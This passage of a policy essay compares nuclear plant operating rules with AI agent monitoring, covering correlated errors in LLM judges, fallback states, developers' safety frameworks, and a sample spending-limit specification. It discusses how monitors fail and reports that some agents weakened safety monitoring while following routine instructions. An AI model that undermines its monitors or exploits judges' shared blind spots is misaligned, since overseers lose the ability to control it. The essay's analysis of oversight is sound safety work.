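Rules like these are weakest where the harm depends on what an action means. A program can confirm that an agent has permission to delete a file, but not that nobody still needs it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that a layer of hand-written rules had a miss rate of 52.9% on test cases from outside the project. Adding rules for cloud services made no difference in the categories that depended on meaning.

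One remedy is to have a second language model judge each action. In the same study, three such judges were right between 83.6% and 85.2% of the time. But the study also confirmed that models from different companies share many of their errors when judging agents' actions. These shared errors could cause a common-mode failure, in which the agent does something harmful and the judge approves it for the same mistaken reason.

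*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the worst case for two models that judge the same claims. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together 0.5% of the time. In the worst case, the better model is wrong only when the other is too, so both are wrong together 5% of the time. The study found a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors. At these error rates, that correlation means both are wrong together about 2.1% of the time, about four times the figure for independent errors.

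Choosing a more accurate guard may not make its errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied more than 350 models, reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The 2026 study also tried probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With probes, the two models wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% when they judged by their written answers. This improvement came from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

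As with the phishing email, even a capable guard may lack the facts it needs. A request to rewrite an essay can look the same whether it comes from a foreign student or a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into a general model cannot provide assurance. They recommend that developers make it easy for companies that build on a model to add their own guards. For example, a company that uses an agent only to pay invoices can have an ordinary program check every payment against an order and a delivery note.

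A language model is still useful as a guard in the middle layer, where it can catch many mistakes that rules miss. But Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning implies that a developer should not use a second model's monitoring to justify a claim that a limit will hold.

### When stopping also does harm

Every version of Simplex needs a safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, so it might circle at a safe height instead. A spacecraft might move into an orbit that stays clear of other craft. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, as Fukushima showed.

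A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car.

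Software agents have a similar problem when a monitor stops them midway through a task, because the damage from half-finished changes stays in place. An agent might have taken £500 out of one account without yet paying it into another, or converted half of a company's customer records to a new format that the old programs cannot read.

Database engineers solved this for small operations decades ago with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect all together or not at all. If the agent makes its changes inside a transaction, the monitor can stop it at any point and the database returns to its previous state. Larger jobs need more planning. The company can convert its records in batches, keep the old copy out of the agent's reach, and keep both formats working until the last batch is finished.

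To apply the recovery region more generally, the monitor should let the agent begin a step only if somebody has already tested a way to complete or undo it without the agent. Hobbs and colleagues call the equivalent property viability, meaning that an action must not remove the last safe option. Some steps can never meet this condition. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer or reliably recover a payment to a stranger, so such actions need a check beforehand, which for serious ones may have to be a person's approval.

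Stopping can also do harm when people rely on the agent's work. If an agent assigns ambulances to emergency calls, switching it off leaves callers waiting, so the service needs a baseline controller. This could perhaps be a simple program that sends the nearest free ambulance, or dispatchers who can take over at once. Dispatchers who have left the job to the agent for a year may be out of practice, like airline pilots who have rarely flown without envelope protection.

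## Writing required actions for an AI developer

When a monitor stops an AI agent, somebody has to decide whether other agents may keep running, how long repairs may take, and who may switch the agent back on. Nuclear plant operators find most such decisions already made in their limiting conditions for operation (LCOs), which include deadlines for completing each action and a default shutdown for any situation not covered.

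Many LCOs concern protective equipment, such as emergency pumps and generators, rather than the reactor itself. An AI counterpart might read, "Two independent monitors must be operable whenever an agent can run code on the company's research computers." Staff could check whether this condition is met without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

### The companies' frameworks, item by item

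AI developers' safety frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The table makes a narrower comparison, between a technical specification and the frameworks of two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

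| Item | Nuclear plant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured condition | Pressures, leak rates, numbers of working pumps | Four capability thresholds, one of them partly numerical | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds, described in words |
| Required action | Listed for each condition | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
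| Deadline | Hours or days to repair the fault | 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model | No fixed period; the model waits for its safeguards |
| Default shutdown | Yes | A delay, but only in certain competitive situations | A halt to developing a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards |
| Testing interval | Set for each test | A risk report every three to six months | No fixed interval |
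| Reporting | To the regulator, for serious departures within hours | Public reports with redactions | Public reports on models |
| Who may change the text | The company applies and the regulator approves | Anthropic's board, after consulting a trust that oversees the company | OpenAI |

Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to progress twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used figures from Anthropic's unredacted August risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, against the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at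 both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Engineers include an allowance for instrument drift in a reactor's pressure trip because they know how far the instruments drift. Nobody has established the error in a figure like 1.97, so nobody knows how far below 2 a precautionary cut-off should be.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, and that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy lists what the company plans to do once the threshold is met, including keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development and publishing risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a related project, an automated search for ways around its safeguards, on 6 October, almost three months before the target date. But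 Anthropic's policy sets no deadline like the one a nuclear plant operator has, who knows on finding a condition met how many hours remain before the reactor must shut down.

Anthropic's policy once came closer to setting a required action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

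Anthropic now commits to delays in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. It can still pause in other cases. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

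Anthropic (2026) records an early lapse in which staff finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The company then also lengthened the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. The NRC's 25% allowance lets a nuclear plant run a three-month test about three weeks late, so a plant could have finished three days late without changing the interval.

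The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a closer equivalent to a trip setting. The company defines critical capability levels and runs tests with a lower alert threshold, so that it has warning before a model reaches one of those levels. It responds to an alert with a plan, and it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. These steps have no fixed deadlines in hours or days, and Google DeepMind can revise the framework on its own.

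### OpenAI's operational rules

OpenAI has also published operational rules that look more like a technical specification than its framework does. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, while a new model, Astra, neared the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. New monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, which requires stronger safeguards.

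OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the models stop. In November OpenAI also described a measurable condition with a required action. Its training jobs run without internet access and stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

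The 35-second stop time does not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* described OpenAI's alerts in August as taking 30 minutes, about fifty times as long as the stop. A useful specification would set a time limit for the whole sequence, from detection to stop, and require staff to test it.

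### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's framework legally binding. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company still decides what its framework requires, so it can make compliance easier by keeping the framework vague.

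The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must define in advance which levels of risk they would accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They must make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market. The code does not, however, set out a table of faults and repair times.

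OpenAI sets out its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document uses the compute thresholds in the law, while the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months under the EU rules, and review the framework itself at least once a year.

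### A specification for a purchasing agent

In this hypothetical specification, a company lets an AI agent buy supplies online. The payment system accepts at most two orders from the agent in any minute, each for no more than £400. Monitor A adds up the agent's spending over the past 24 hours from the company's order records, and monitor B does the same from the bank's records. Either monitor can block the agent's payments.

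**Safety limit.** The agent must not spend more than £10,000 in any 24 hours.

**Trip setting.** Each monitor blocks payments when its total reaches £8,000. Its figures may be a minute old, and the block may take another minute to work. Up to four orders, worth £1,600, could go through in those two minutes. The remaining £400 of the margin allows for delivery charges and exchange rates.

**LCO.** Both monitors must be operable whenever the agent can place orders. A monitor is operable if its figures are no more than a minute old, it can block payments within another minute, and its settings match a copy the agent cannot change.

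| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor is inoperable | Lower the other monitor's trip setting to £2,000 | 15 minutes |
| One monitor is inoperable | Check that the other does not have the same fault | 1 hour |
| One monitor is inoperable | Restore it | 24 hours |
| Both monitors are inoperable | Block the agent's payments at the bank | 5 minutes |
| Staff miss a deadline, or find a fault this table does not cover | Block payments, then complete or cancel unfinished orders by hand | 5 minutes, and 4 hours |
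| The agent exceeds the safety limit | Block payments until the finance director, who does not manage the agent, approves a restart | 5 minutes |

Under the surveillance requirement, staff suspend the agent every seven days and send each monitor dummy orders until it blocks them. A second person then confirms that both monitors are back in service and set to £8,000. This check is included because staff at Three Mile Island probably left two valves closed after a test.

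If each monitor develops a hidden fault once a year, the weekly test finds it after three and a half days on average, so each monitor is out of service about 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, both monitors are out together about 0.01% of the time. If a bad software update also disables both once every ten years, that adds about 0.1%, ten times as much. Installing updates on one monitor at a time, with a test in between, would probably help more than testing twice a week.

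### Where the specification fails the British tests

The specification meets several of ONR's tests for operating rules. It sets limits rather than giving instructions, staff can measure pounds directly, and the trip setting allows for delay.

This required action doesn't give staff enough time to act. At two £400 orders a minute, the agent can spend £4,000 in the five minutes that staff have to block payments. If both monitors fail when the total is £7,500, the agent could reach £11,500. The completion time starts only when somebody discovers the fault, which could be the next morning. The payment system should instead block the agent automatically when it stops receiving a signal from both monitors, as OpenAI's Control Room does when Control Room itself fails.

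The wording is also ambiguous. A subscription at £30 a month with a one-year minimum commits the company to £360, but the bank's records show only £30 on the day. The specification needs to define spending as money committed, which monitor B cannot measure.

ONR also expects rules to cover every identified hazard and to follow from the safety case. The £10,000 limit is based on what the company is willing to lose in a day, not on an analysis of how purchases could cause harm. The agent could spend £40 on a dangerous chemical or send a customer's private details to a supplier while staying well below the limit. A list of approved suppliers and products would help prevent the chemical purchase. A rule that each purchase must be "appropriate" would cover more hazards, but staff could not measure compliance with it.

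Finally, ONR does not require rules for limits that a facility physically cannot exceed. A prepaid card that the bank tops up to £5,000 each midnight would cap spending at £10,000 in any 24 hours without relying on either monitor. A British regulator would probably ask the company why it had not used one.

### Two tests from 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. Under an LCO like the one above, a monitor whose settings no longer match the protected copy is inoperable whatever the agent intended, and the completion times apply. SB 53 is narrower, counting a model's interference with monitoring as a critical safety incident only if the model used deception and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Staff can compare two settings files immediately, but investigating whether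 an incident meets SB 53's test may take days. The LCO is useful only if the agent cannot alter the protected copy or the program that compares the two.

The second test concerns training. In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

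In one respect this is how an LCO should work, because the company did not start an activity while its protections fell short. But Amodei's announcement gave no measurable standard that an outsider could check Anthropic against in January. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead an employee to speak out. That is some protection, but it depends on an employee taking a personal risk.

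Two related measures are easier to check. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. An inspector with access to the company's logs could verify the 14-day wait without judging any alignment research.

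OpenAI had slowed down earlier. In August it paused, for two weeks, one kind of training on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence about Astra's abilities. Each company set its own conditions for resuming.

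### Licences, inspectors and permission to restart

A US nuclear company cannot make that choice alone. The NRC can suspend or revoke its licence, and a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit cannot restart without the NRC's approval. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, although no reactor had exceeded a safety limit. The plant needed the NRC's permission to restart and stayed shut for about two years. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating plant. They work there daily and can enter the control room and read the records, but they sometimes miss problems, as they did at Davis-Besse.

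The strongest reason for AI to have such institutions comes from Anthropic's explanation for dropping its unconditional commitment to pause. If stopping alone puts a careful company at a disadvantage, a rule that stops every company removes much of that disadvantage, at least within one country. Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wants legislation that requires testing by government or licensed testers, bars companies from training or releasing models past certain thresholds without better safeguards, and places evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who resemble resident inspectors but are there by the company's consent and cannot order it to stop.

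In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement, a federal law requiring a government centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, operators who miss a deadline must shut down. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one from Anthropic, modelled on the FAA, under which the government could block or reverse a release. Khan thinks government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading American developers. Placing resident inspectors at five companies would also be a small commitment compared with the NRC's programme, which covers more than 50 plants.

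The first argument against fixed licence terms is that the risks of AI are hard to measure. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even skill at cyberattacks and weapons. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest proposal for shared limits relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but does not set a threshold. Like computing power, perplexity is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before certain frontier training runs continue, but concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

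The companies also revise their rules far faster than a regulator would. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, two of them 27 days apart. At the NRC, the usual 30-day comment period on the first of those two would still have been open when the second took effect. Some of the changes corrected defects, such as an ambiguous definition, that would have lasted longer in a licence containing the earlier wording. But the same freedom lets a company relax a limit it is approaching, which the approval process is meant to prevent.

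These objections apply much more strongly to licensing capability thresholds than to licensing protective equipment. A regulator can require that a model's monitors work, that staff test the stopping system every week, that agents cannot edit the logs, and that someone outside the company approves a restart after a serious breach, all without measuring the model's skill at cyberattacks. Those requirements would stay useful when the model changed, though the regulator would have to check that the monitors still worked on the new one.

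Nuclear regulators started before they had a settled system. US plants ran under technical specifications for about 25 years before the NRC adopted criteria for their contents. But regulators could measure pressure and temperature from the start, and they knew that shutting the reactor down was usually safer. An AI developer's first licence terms would have to specify which systems should stop and which need a replacement ready because people depend on them.
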